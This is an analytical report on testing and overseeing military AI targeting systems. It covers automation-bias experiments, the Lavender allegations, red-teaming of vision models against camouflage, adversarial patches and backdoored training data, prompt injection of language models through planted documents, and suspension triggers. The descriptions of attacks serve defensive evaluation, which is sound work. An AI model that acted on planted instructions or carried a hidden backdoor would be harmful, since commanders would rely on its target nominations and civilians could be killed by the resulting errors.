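True scores are of little use if analysts ignore them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook things because the software did not flag them (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice that deserves to be followed. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

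*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

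People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a little more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people too trusting. This is plausible, but switching doesn't always show too much trust, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

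Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice against a picture guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

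The cadets were clearly less likely to be misled, but the reason is uncertain. They answered 77 percent of the practice questions correctly, against 52 percent for the public, and people who can do a task themselves need less advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this difference, because each score is based on only five questions. The public sample also dates from 2022 and covers nine countries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

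The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would be a serious aversion to AI advice. This figure is probably much too high. The paper counts 1,592 trials for the public, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that 702 people would have had. The count therefore seems to include trials in which people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

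Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. In the experiment, this description had no connection with whether the advice was right. This result is more useful to an overseer. If officers respond this strongly to a claim that a system has been tested, the claim needs to be true and should give the test conditions.

Better models can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 nominations and analysts catch 85 of them, leaving 15. If an improved version makes only 20 errors but analysts have stopped checking, all 20 get through. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that, over time, analysts who always defer to software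 may lose the skill to assess targets themselves.

Both experiments had limits that matter for targeting. Respondents made ten quick decisions with no real consequences, no night shift and no commander waiting for targets. They also received advice only after giving their own answer, whereas an analyst using Maven usually sees the yellow box first. The design could not detect errors of omission.

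### What is alleged about Lavender?

The gravest allegations of automation bias in war concern Lavender, an Israeli system. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said the software rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on similarities to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

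According to these sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people about two weeks into the war and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without checking the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and said this added no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". The officer also said that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when it had too few targets.

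The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The military's directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm.

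Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, noted that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews took only seconds are likely incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post article, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence level commanders chose to accept. The IDF's reply describes what its rules require, which is weak evidence of what officers did in the first weeks of the war.

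The evidence that a rating system existed is stronger. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The officer said staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. This account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it has no system that tries to predict who is a terrorist.

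If the figures are right, the check of several hundred names was a poor basis for approving the lists. With 30 errors in a sample of 300, the true error rate could be from about 7 to 14 percent. At 10 percent, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people with no affiliation with Hamas. The check also measured affiliation, a looser standard than being a lawful target. One source said the training data included civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants.

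The sample would also have stopped being valid once officers lowered the threshold. Suppose 10,000 people are above the old threshold and 10 percent of them are wrongly marked. If a lower threshold adds 5,000 people, of whom 40 percent are wrongly marked, the error rate for the whole list doubles to 20 percent. An overseer would need a reliability diagram to see this in advance. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

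The alleged check could catch very few mistakes, because a civilian man the software had wrongly marked would pass it. A proper review would have taken much longer, but a large intelligence service could probably have done one. At half an hour per person, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have reviewed all 37,000 names in a little over three weeks.

### Testing the analyst and the model together

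Separate tests of the model and the analyst could not have measured what a 20-second review adds. For instance, Bloomberg published separate Maven scores for the software and the analysts, but an overseer would also need the score for analysts using the software.

Several military writers have asked for such tests. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, recommends evaluating the human and the machine as one system, in conditions like those in which it will be used. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that nobody can have justified confidence in a model that works well alone but confuses its operators. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want evaluations to include time-pressured scenarios.

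An overseer should require a trial with three parts, in which analysts work alone, the model works alone, and analysts work with the model. All three should use the same vehicles, and no analyst should see the same vehicle twice. The analysts should be ordinary members of the unit, assigned at random, working full shifts with the usual interruptions and deadlines. Results for 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, might look like this (the figures are invented):

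| Arrangement | Launchers approved (of 100) | Other vehicles approved (of 900) | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone, 20 seconds per vehicle | 70 | 27 | 5.6 hours |
| Model alone | 90 | 45 | None |
| Analyst reviews each nomination for 20 seconds | 89 | 40 | 45 minutes |
| Analyst reviews each nomination for two minutes | 85 | 9 | 4.5 hours |

A 20-second review removes only five of the model's 45 false positives, so the human check is mostly nominal. A two-minute review removes 36 but also wrongly rejects five real launchers. It still leaves fewer false positives and misses fewer launchers than an analyst working alone, and it takes less time. A commander could use these results to justify a minimum review time, or to require a unit with less time to nominate fewer targets.

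The same trial can measure automation bias directly. Suppose that analysts working without the model approved 12 of the 45 vehicles it wrongly nominated, and that analysts who saw its nominations and had the same 20 seconds approved 40. The model's influence would then probably account for about 28 of the 40 mistakes. Testers can measure errors of omission in a similar way, by giving analysts the whole video and counting the launchers that they find without the software but miss when they use it and it doesn't flag them.

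Testers should also run the trial with and without confidence scores on the screen. If analysts use the scores well, they will review nominations marked 60 percent for longer, and reject them more often, than those marked 95 percent. If the scores make no difference, the programme could try another format, such as "of 100 nominations like this one, 70 were right". The trial needs a few dozen analysts, because with only two, even a thousand decisions would mostly reflect their individual habits.

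Analysts' habits may change after a model is fielded, especially if it seems reliable. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If an analyst approves 300 nominations in a row that a calibrated model marked 90 percent, about 30 of them were probably wrong. Airport security services test screeners by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether the screeners notice. A targeting unit could do the same with nominations known to be wrong, provided the software blocks them before they reach anyone who can order a strike.

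## What should adversarial testing cover?

Ordinary tests estimate how often a model fails on objects that nobody has altered to fool it. In war, the enemy has some control over what the model sees. Suppose a model misses only 1 percent of rocket launchers in a test, and the ones it misses happen to be carrying hay bales. If the enemy notices, it will soon put hay bales on every launcher, and the model may miss nearly all of them, even though the 1 percent figure was correct for crews who weren't trying to hide from software.

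Russian crews in Ukraine have begun painting military trucks with zebra stripes to try to confuse AI drones, according to *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explains in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images on which developers trained the model. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The crews can then choose another pattern. Humphreys gives no figure for how often the stripes succeed.

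Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, employs skilled people to play the enemy before the real one has a chance.

### What should the testers know about the model?

In a full-knowledge (white-box) test, the testers have the model file and a description of its defences, so they can calculate which changes to an object will mislead the model most. In a no-knowledge (black-box) test, they have neither, so they usually develop an attack on a similar public model and try it on the real one. This works if the two models share a weakness.

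Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, ran tests close to both extremes on software that finds cars in overhead pictures. Some attackers knew the defence and had the finished model, while others had only a public model and the same training pictures. Their defence, which developers can train with fewer than 1,000 labelled images, kept the software's confidence above 0.90 on ordinary pictures and, under attack, up to 0.32 higher than the best earlier defences did.

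An overseer needs results from attacks made with full knowledge of the model and from attacks made with none. If 70 in 100 attacks succeed with full knowledge and 10 in 100 with none, most of the model's protection depends on keeping it secret. The enemy could end that protection by recovering a crashed drone with the model on board. The statement of use limits should therefore list the uses that must stop if a copy is lost. If the force has adapted a model that anyone can download, the overseer should assume that the enemy already knows a great deal about it.

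### Five threats and how to test for them

Camouflage hides real targets, and decoys lead the model to nominate false ones. Testers can ask one of the force's own camouflage units to hide borrowed vehicles and set out dummies. They then measure recall for the hidden vehicles, the share of dummies that the model nominates, and the time analysts lose checking them (200 dummies at two minutes each take almost seven hours). Everyday objects may be enough to confuse a model. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes US Central Command's technology chief, who said many models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. If netting cuts recall from 80 percent to 20, the use limits should forbid treating an area as empty because the model found nothing there. If the model nominates most of the dummies, the limits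 should require confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

Paint and printed patterns can fool a model even when a person can still recognise the vehicle. Testers should compare a plain vehicle, one with a random pattern and one with a pattern designed to fool the model. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared all three on digital images. A standard detection score fell from 56 percent for plain cars to 20 percent with a random pattern and 6 percent with a designed pattern on the roof. The random pattern produced almost three-quarters of the full drop in this score, so an enemy without any expertise could have achieved much of it, although Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the designed patterns.

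Changing an object's appearance can also make a harmless thing look dangerous. RAND, a US research institute, cites a 2018 experiment in which software classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Testers should therefore alter the appearance of civilian vehicles too and measure the false-positive rate. If a pattern can make the model nominate a bus as a target, the use limits should exclude roads with civilian traffic until developers have fixed the fault.

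An enemy can corrupt training data by breaking into a database or by staging scenes for drones to film. It may want to make the model worse in general or to install a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a certain trigger appears. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test, because the test images don't contain the trigger. Testers should plant false examples in a copy of the training system, then measure how many the programme's checks catch and how much the rest change the model. With good data records, they can also trace which models used each planted example. If the checks catch only 30 of 100 planted examples, the use limits should bar models trained on data from sources the enemy could have reached.

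Language models can be misled by a false report or by a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, such as a command to disregard other sources. Suppose testers have a model rank targets in 300 cases, with and without a planted document, and the ranking changes in 45. They should also run the cases twice without the document, because the model's answers vary anyway. If 20 rankings change between those two runs, the document probably accounts for only about 25 of the 45 changes. Analysts should see the same false reports, since they may be fooled too. If planted text changes rankings more often than the overseer accepts, the model may be fit to extract place names, but not to rank targets from documents that an enemy could have written.

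Adversarial attacks are more dangerous when a model can act on what it reads. An Army official warned of this risk with cybersecurity agents in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), saying that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

An attacker in the supply chain can alter a model file, software library, chip or update before the force receives it. Testers can swap in harmless altered components on an isolated network and record how many the checks reject, how long detection takes and how many systems each component reaches. If an altered update gets through, the force should stop accepting automatic updates for any use connected with targeting. A fingerprint check will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the testers approved it.

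### Do laboratory attacks work in the field?

Attacks often weaken when they move from digital images to the real world, and the strongest digital attack may not be the strongest outdoors. On digital images, Woo and Lee's most effective pattern was a set of strips around the car, which cut the model's confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for a sheet on the roof. They then printed both and filmed real cars from about 40 metres up. In two comparisons in sunlight, the roof sheet cut confidence by 75 and 71 percent, while the strips cut it by 57 and 25 percent, so a team that had printed only the strips would have underestimated the threat.

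Light and distance also affect how well a pattern works. At 60 metres, one of Woo and Lee's roof sheets reduced the detector's confidence to 21 percent of its usual level in shade and 51 percent in sun. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also found that printed patterns worked less well in brighter light. They weakened with distance too, as the detector's average precision rose from 60 percent at the closest range to 85 percent at 9 metres. Neither result can be assumed to hold for a drone at 3,000 metres, because a powerful lens may show the pattern as clearly as an ordinary camera does from nearby. Testers should record how many pixels the pattern covers as well as the distance.

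There is less evidence on weather. Woo and Lee added artificial rain, snow and fog to their digital images, and the score for plain cars dropped from 56 to 34 percent without any attack. They tested their printed patterns only in sun and shade.

In other experiments, attacks still worked fairly well in the physical world. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model of a vehicle. These rates were lower than in simulation, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success with printed patterns in real scenes.

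Defences can also fail against physical attacks. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), a defence that had done well on digital images failed against printed clothing 87.5 percent of the time. Another defence, tested in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses*, tended to mistake people for adversarial patterns, causing detection errors. In targeting, this could hide civilians near a target. Testers should therefore repeat the ordinary error tests with each defence switched on.

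In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks meant to hide road signs from four commercial car models, without access to the cars' software. Only two of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked, or 7 percent, compared with an average of 52 percent in the original papers. The attacks that did work succeeded every time.

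One likely reason is that many of these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed on every frame in which the software could detect it. If the attack works on 90 percent of frames and the frames are independent, it will hide a sign through 20 frames only 12 percent of the time. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so one that works on just 10 percent of frames will succeed within 20 frames 88 percent of the time. Real frames are not independent, but a similar difference would apply to targeting software that keeps each detection on a map until an analyst removes it. Such software would be harder to hide from and easier to fool with decoys, so testers have to attack the complete system and not just the model.

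### GARD, SABER and the Pentagon's exercises

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research for the Pentagon, ran a programme called GARD to develop defences against broad categories of deception. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek gave the example of a sticker that makes software classify a tank as a school bus. He said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA's programme summary, *GARD*, lists a public testing platform, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a collection of images for studying physical patterns, and training material. These are useful to any tester, but the summary gives no error rates for a military system.

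DARPA's SABER programme, which follows earlier work in this field, is meant to attack complete systems in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" because nobody had demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points of attack, from the scene in front of the sensor to the finished model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argued that earlier work had focused too much on the model alone.

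SABER plans four experiments on a self-driving ground vehicle and four on a drone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will work with four levels of access, from full knowledge to a "hidden box", and will test corrupted data pipelines. Its effectiveness score is:

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

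P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. The programme's goal is to raise R by 40 percent by the fourth experiment. If the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.5, R is 2. Halving the time and cost raises R to 3, which beats the goal even though the attack does no more damage. An overseer should therefore ask for the three figures separately, because only P measures the attack's effect on the system, while T and C indicate how easily an enemy could repeat it.

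No results from SABER appear to be public yet. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. By then US forces had already used Maven in the war with Iran. SABER tests autonomous vehicles and excludes language models, so it would not have covered all of Maven. Its methods could still help with testing decision support, because its red team also tries to degrade the human supervisor's decisions.

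The Pentagon's best-documented public test of language models concerned medicine. More than 200 clinicians and analysts tested three models on summarising patients' notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to DefenseScoop (2025). OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* notes that an earlier test, in spring 2024, offered a cash bounty. The 800 findings show that a varied group can expose many problems quickly. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts, and the findings are little evidence of how the models would handle a forged intelligence report.

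### How much does a passed test prove?

A red team may fail to break a model because the model is robust or because the team lacked time, skill or luck. The team's report should therefore state how many people worked for how long, what access they had and which attacks they tried. The overseer can also test the team by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system. If the team finds six of ten planted weaknesses and nine real ones, the system probably had about 15 real weaknesses, six of them still undiscovered. The true number is likely to be higher, because planted weaknesses are often easier to find than real ones.

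The overseer cannot simply publish the findings, because the enemy could use a working attack on a fielded model. SABER requires secret clearances for its exercises, and DARPA must approve any publication. GARD's manager, quoted by MeriTalk, argued for openness, saying that cryptography improved because its experts let outsiders attack their methods. The two positions are compatible if the force publishes its test methods and general defences but keeps the specific attack secret. Analysts still need a usable warning, for example that the model is unreliable for vehicles on bridges, but they can be warned without learning which pattern fools it.

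The Department of Defense guidebook warns that rapid changes in configuration make it hard to generalise from particular tests. For example, retraining a model to recognise striped trucks may bring back a weakness that developers fixed a month earlier. The programme should keep every successful attack and rerun it on each new version to check whether old weaknesses have returned. It will still need people to find new ones.

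### Why the supplier should take part but not be in charge

A supplier's engineers have a conflict of interest, and they may also overlook a weakness because they share the assumptions that caused it. The experts convened for the CNAS paper recommend independent red-teaming and specific tests for attacks on data and models. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon red-team models before deployment and move beyond vendor-led pilots. Intelligence agencies already have a precedent in TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), credits separate test teams from two government laboratories and two university-run centres.

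Suppliers have good arguments for taking part in testing. They know where the software is fragile, they can provide the access that a full-knowledge test requires, and they may be the only ones who can fix the faults testers find. They also have trade secrets to protect. Defence contractors such as BAE Systems supply red-team members, so a competitor could end up examining a supplier's model. The force can address that concern by excluding direct competitors and having testers work on government-controlled computers.

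The supplier should run its own tests first, answer the red team's questions and receive the findings it needs for repairs. It should not choose the attacks or edit the report. The red team should also hold back some successful attacks of each kind, because a supplier that sees all of them can train the model to resist only those. If the repaired version resists the 20 attacks the supplier saw but fails against eight of the ten held back, the developers have mostly trained it to resist the specific attacks they saw.

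## When should a fielded model be suspended, and how does it return?

A model that has passed every test can still perform worse in use when its surroundings change. Degradation is a fall in performance below the level at which the overseer approved the model. A suspension criterion is a condition, set in advance, for taking a model or one of its uses out of service until someone has reviewed it. Without a criterion set in advance, officers may have to improvise one during a campaign, when they depend on the model they are judging.

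Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, argues that new knowledge about a model should reopen its approval, even if nothing else has changed. Kwik imagines a language model that helps officers analyse targets. After a month, a campaign group reports that many of the approved targets were civilians. The officers had typed their questions in a hurry, and the model had learned to treat urgent wording as a request for speed over accuracy. This fault was present from the first day. Most rules require a new review only after a change to the software or its surroundings, so they would not have required one here. Kwik's argument seems right, since a fault is equally dangerous to civilians no matter when it arose.

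### Triggers and graded responses

An overseer has four main responses, in rising order of severity. It can warn analysts about the problem and leave the model running. It can narrow the model's use by removing some places, conditions or target classes from the approved list. It can suspend one function, for example by switching off target ranking while the software continues to mark vehicles. Finally, it can withdraw the whole model from every unit that has it.

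| Trigger | Example of a criterion | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error | The running sum of checked errors (explained below) reaches 4 | Suspend the function that made the errors |
| Loss of calibration | Fewer than 170 of the last 200 nominations marked 90 percent were right | Warn analysts and take the scores off their screens |
| Input outside the envelope | The camera, altitude, region or season is not on the approved list | Narrow the use by blocking that input |
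| Serious incident | Credible evidence that a nomination led to a strike on civilians | Suspend nominations of that target class in every unit |
| Compromised supplier | Evidence that an outsider altered a model file or its training data | Withdraw every version that may be affected |
| Untested update | The model file's fingerprint differs from the approved one | Withdraw the new version and restore the approved one |
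| Missing monitoring data | A unit's logs or checks are overdue | Warn the unit, then suspend after a fixed delay |

The calibration criterion allows for chance, since a well-calibrated model would fail it in only about one sample in a hundred. Suspension should also cover nominations the model has already made. If 300 are still on target lists when the model is suspended, analysts need to re-check each one before anyone attacks it.

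Deciding how far a restriction should extend is harder when nobody yet knows the cause. In another of Kwik's examples, autonomous drones kill civilians because a pattern on the region's traditional clothing confuses the software at a certain angle. Commanders know only that the victims were local civilians. Kwik would accept grounding the drones, flying them only where extra surveillance has found no local civilians, or keeping them for defence in places without civilians. A commander who merely checked that nobody nearby was wearing the traditional clothing would be guessing at the cause, correctly in this example but without evidence.

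Kwik recommends acting on the broadest plausible explanation until there is better evidence. Following this literally could mean shutting down a model after any unexplained mistake, because "the model does not work" is always a plausible explanation. A programme could instead set a default in advance, such as suspending the model's use for that target class across the region where the error occurred, and then widen or narrow the restriction as investigators learn more.

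### A cumulative-sum test

Suppose the overseer approved a model with an error rate of 5 percent and considers 15 percent unacceptable. Investigators check a random sample of the strikes that began with the model's nominations, and the programme keeps a running sum:

after an error: new sum = old sum + 1.10

after a correct case: new sum = old sum − 0.11, or zero if that would be negative

When the sum reaches 4, the programme suspends the model. Statisticians call this a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM.

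The two steps come from the error rates. An error is three times as likely at 15 percent as at the approved rate of 5 percent, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. A correct case is slightly less likely at the worse rate (85 percent against 95), and the logarithm of 85/95 is −0.11. The sum therefore measures how strongly recent cases favour the worse rate over the approved one. Because the sum never falls below zero, a good month cannot offset errors in a later one.

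Four errors in a row trip the test, since they add up to 4.40. Five errors within any 18 cases also trip it. Ten correct cases cancel one error, so the sum tends to climb only when more than one case in 11 is wrong. A model whose error rate has risen from 5 to 8 percent could therefore stay in service for a long time, and an overseer who objects to 8 percent should choose different steps.

An exact calculation shows that, on average, the test takes about 49 checked cases to catch an error rate of 15 percent, and gives a false alarm about every 1,500 cases while the rate stays at 5 percent. A simpler approximation gives 43 and 980, because it assumes the sum lands exactly on the threshold of 4, when it usually jumps past it. Lowering the threshold to 3 would cut the approximate figures to 29 and 320, and raising it to 5 would increase them to 57 and 2,800.

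If investigators check one strike in ten, they reach 43 cases only after 430 strikes, about 65 of which will have hit the wrong target. If they check every strike, the same test triggers suspension after about six wrong strikes. False alarms are a smaller problem. US forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, and checking a tenth of them would have produced roughly one false suspension.

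A single sum can hide a failure in one condition. If the force divides its strikes equally among 20 conditions and the model fails in only one, the programme needs 43 checked cases from that condition, which takes 860 checks across 8,600 strikes. The programme should keep a separate sum for each condition and check a larger share of strikes in the conditions with the least test evidence.

### Why ground truth is late and biased

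At the average pace of the Iran campaign, 430 strikes would take about 30 hours, but finding out what they hit takes much longer. If checking each strike took two weeks, the force would strike another 4,800 targets before the results that trigger the test came in. The sum is therefore better at limiting a long failure than at stopping a short one.

Armed forces also collect little of the evidence the test needs. Drawing on research by Hathaway and Khan, Kwik describes US assessments after attacks as slow, under-resourced and often incomplete, especially in hard-to-reach places. Most are meant to establish whether the attack achieved its military purpose or whether the target needs another strike.

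The cases that investigators resolve are a biased sample, because errors near a hospital or a journalist are discovered more often than errors in a remote valley. Suppose investigators select 100 strikes at random but can establish the facts for only 60, and find three errors. The error rate is 5 percent among the resolved cases, but could be anywhere from 3 to 43 percent among all 100. The programme should publish the number of unresolved cases beside the error rate, and treat a rise in that number as missing monitoring data.

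Investigators may also record a dead farmer as a fighter and so miss the model's error. If they recognise only half the errors of a model that is wrong 15 percent of the time, its apparent error rate is 7.5 percent, which is too low to make the sum climb steadily. The test would then need about 240 checked cases instead of 43. An assessor from outside the unit that approved the strike has less reason to decide doubtful cases in the unit's favour.

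Nominated targets that nobody attacked are a neglected source of evidence, because no strike has destroyed what was there. For example, a drone can follow a suspected rocket launcher until it unloads hay at a farm, which shows that the model misidentified it. Checking rejected nominations also shows whether the model has become worse, even if the strike record remains clean because analysts are rejecting more of its output.

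Results are more useful when units pool them. In the drone example, each platoon commander saw a few mistakes and could dismiss them as accidents. Suppose ten units each find two errors in 20 checked cases. If the true error rate were 5 percent, a single unit would see at least two errors about a quarter of the time, but the ten units together would see at least 20 errors in 200 cases only about three times in a thousand.

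### Proxies for ground truth

A proxy is a measurement that is available quickly and tends to change when the error rate does. One proxy is how often analysts reject the model's nominations. If they normally reject 20 percent but one week reject 140 out of 400, instead of the usual 80, something has probably gone wrong. A low rejection rate is less informative, since it could mean that the model is excellent or that tired analysts are approving everything. Analysts can provide a better measure by labeling a random sample of video before they see the model's answer.

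Software can also detect shifts in the input. It can compare the brightness, contrast and object sizes in this week's images with those in the test images, or flag that the model now labels 6 percent of vehicles as launchers, up from 2 percent. These checks take seconds and need no ground truth. But the size of a shift doesn't reliably show how much it harms the model. Fresh snow greatly changes a colour image but may do little harm to a model that uses a thermal camera, while a small painted pattern can defeat a model and barely change the statistics.

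Engineers can also run a fixed set of old test images through the model every day. If an answer changes, the software has been altered or the computer is faulty. This test cannot show whether the model fails on new camouflage, because the old images do not contain it.

None of these proxies measures harm directly, so one alone should usually lead to a warning and faster checks on the ground. Two together can justify stronger action. For example, if disagreement doubles in a province where the images have also changed, the programme should narrow the model's use there before the strike results arrive.

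### Nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation has the most precise triggers. *Technical specifications*, a section of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires each reactor licence to include limiting conditions for operation, which are the lowest equipment performance levels needed for safe operation. If a plant does not meet one, its operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the licence permits. If a plant breaches a safety limit, which protects the barriers that contain radioactive material, the operator must shut down the reactor and cannot restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives permission.

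The NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, part of the licence for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, sets a timetable for shutting down a reactor. Operators who have no other permitted remedy must start within an hour and reach hot standby within seven hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. A targeting unit could follow a similar schedule, stopping new nominations immediately and having several hours to move its current work to another method.

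Nuclear rules also cover missed checks. At the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, operators who discover that they have missed a required check have 24 hours or the normal interval between checks, whichever is longer, to do it, according to NRC's *SR Applicability*. If they still haven't done it by then, they must treat the equipment as having failed. Under the same rule, a military programme could not keep a model in service by neglecting to measure its performance. Units that keep radio silence would need a longer delay, agreed before the mission.

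The reactor analogy is limited because operators can read a reactor's pressure immediately, whereas a model's error rate is an estimate from late and incomplete reports. Unlike a reactor, a unit under attack may also have no safe state to return to.

### Aircraft

Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a binding directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. This trigger suits software well because every copy of a model version is identical, while aircraft of the same type can differ in age and wear. An error in one unit's copy is therefore evidence about all of them.

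The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of waiting too long to suspend a system. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA gave pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying. A second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft under a separate emergency power. *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (FAA, 2020) describes this power, which applies when the agency's head finds an emergency related to safety in air commerce. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the grounding lasted 20 months, according to FlightGlobal (2020).

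The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the grounding but required each operator to complete repairs, new pilot training and maintenance before flying the aircraft again. A corrected model should likewise return to one unit at a time, once that unit's analysts have learned what went wrong and how the new version differs.

### Medical AI

US rules on medical software are mainly useful for planned updates. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, give the tests and pass marks for each, and assess the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer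 can release updates that follow it without another submission.

For a vehicle-recognition model, the plan might allow retraining on new pictures of the same vehicles, provided that the new version passes the old tests in every approved region. Adding a target class would fall outside the plan and require a new approval. This would make frequent updates practical while ensuring that each one is tested. Medical manufacturers generally run the planned tests themselves, but for military models the independent overseer should still run them.

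### Patriot batteries in 2003

The two Patriot incidents described earlier show that restrictions commanders improvise in war can fail. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew that shot down the British Tornado, killing two airmen, had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". The standby order that followed failed less than two weeks later, after radar interference produced a false missile track. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

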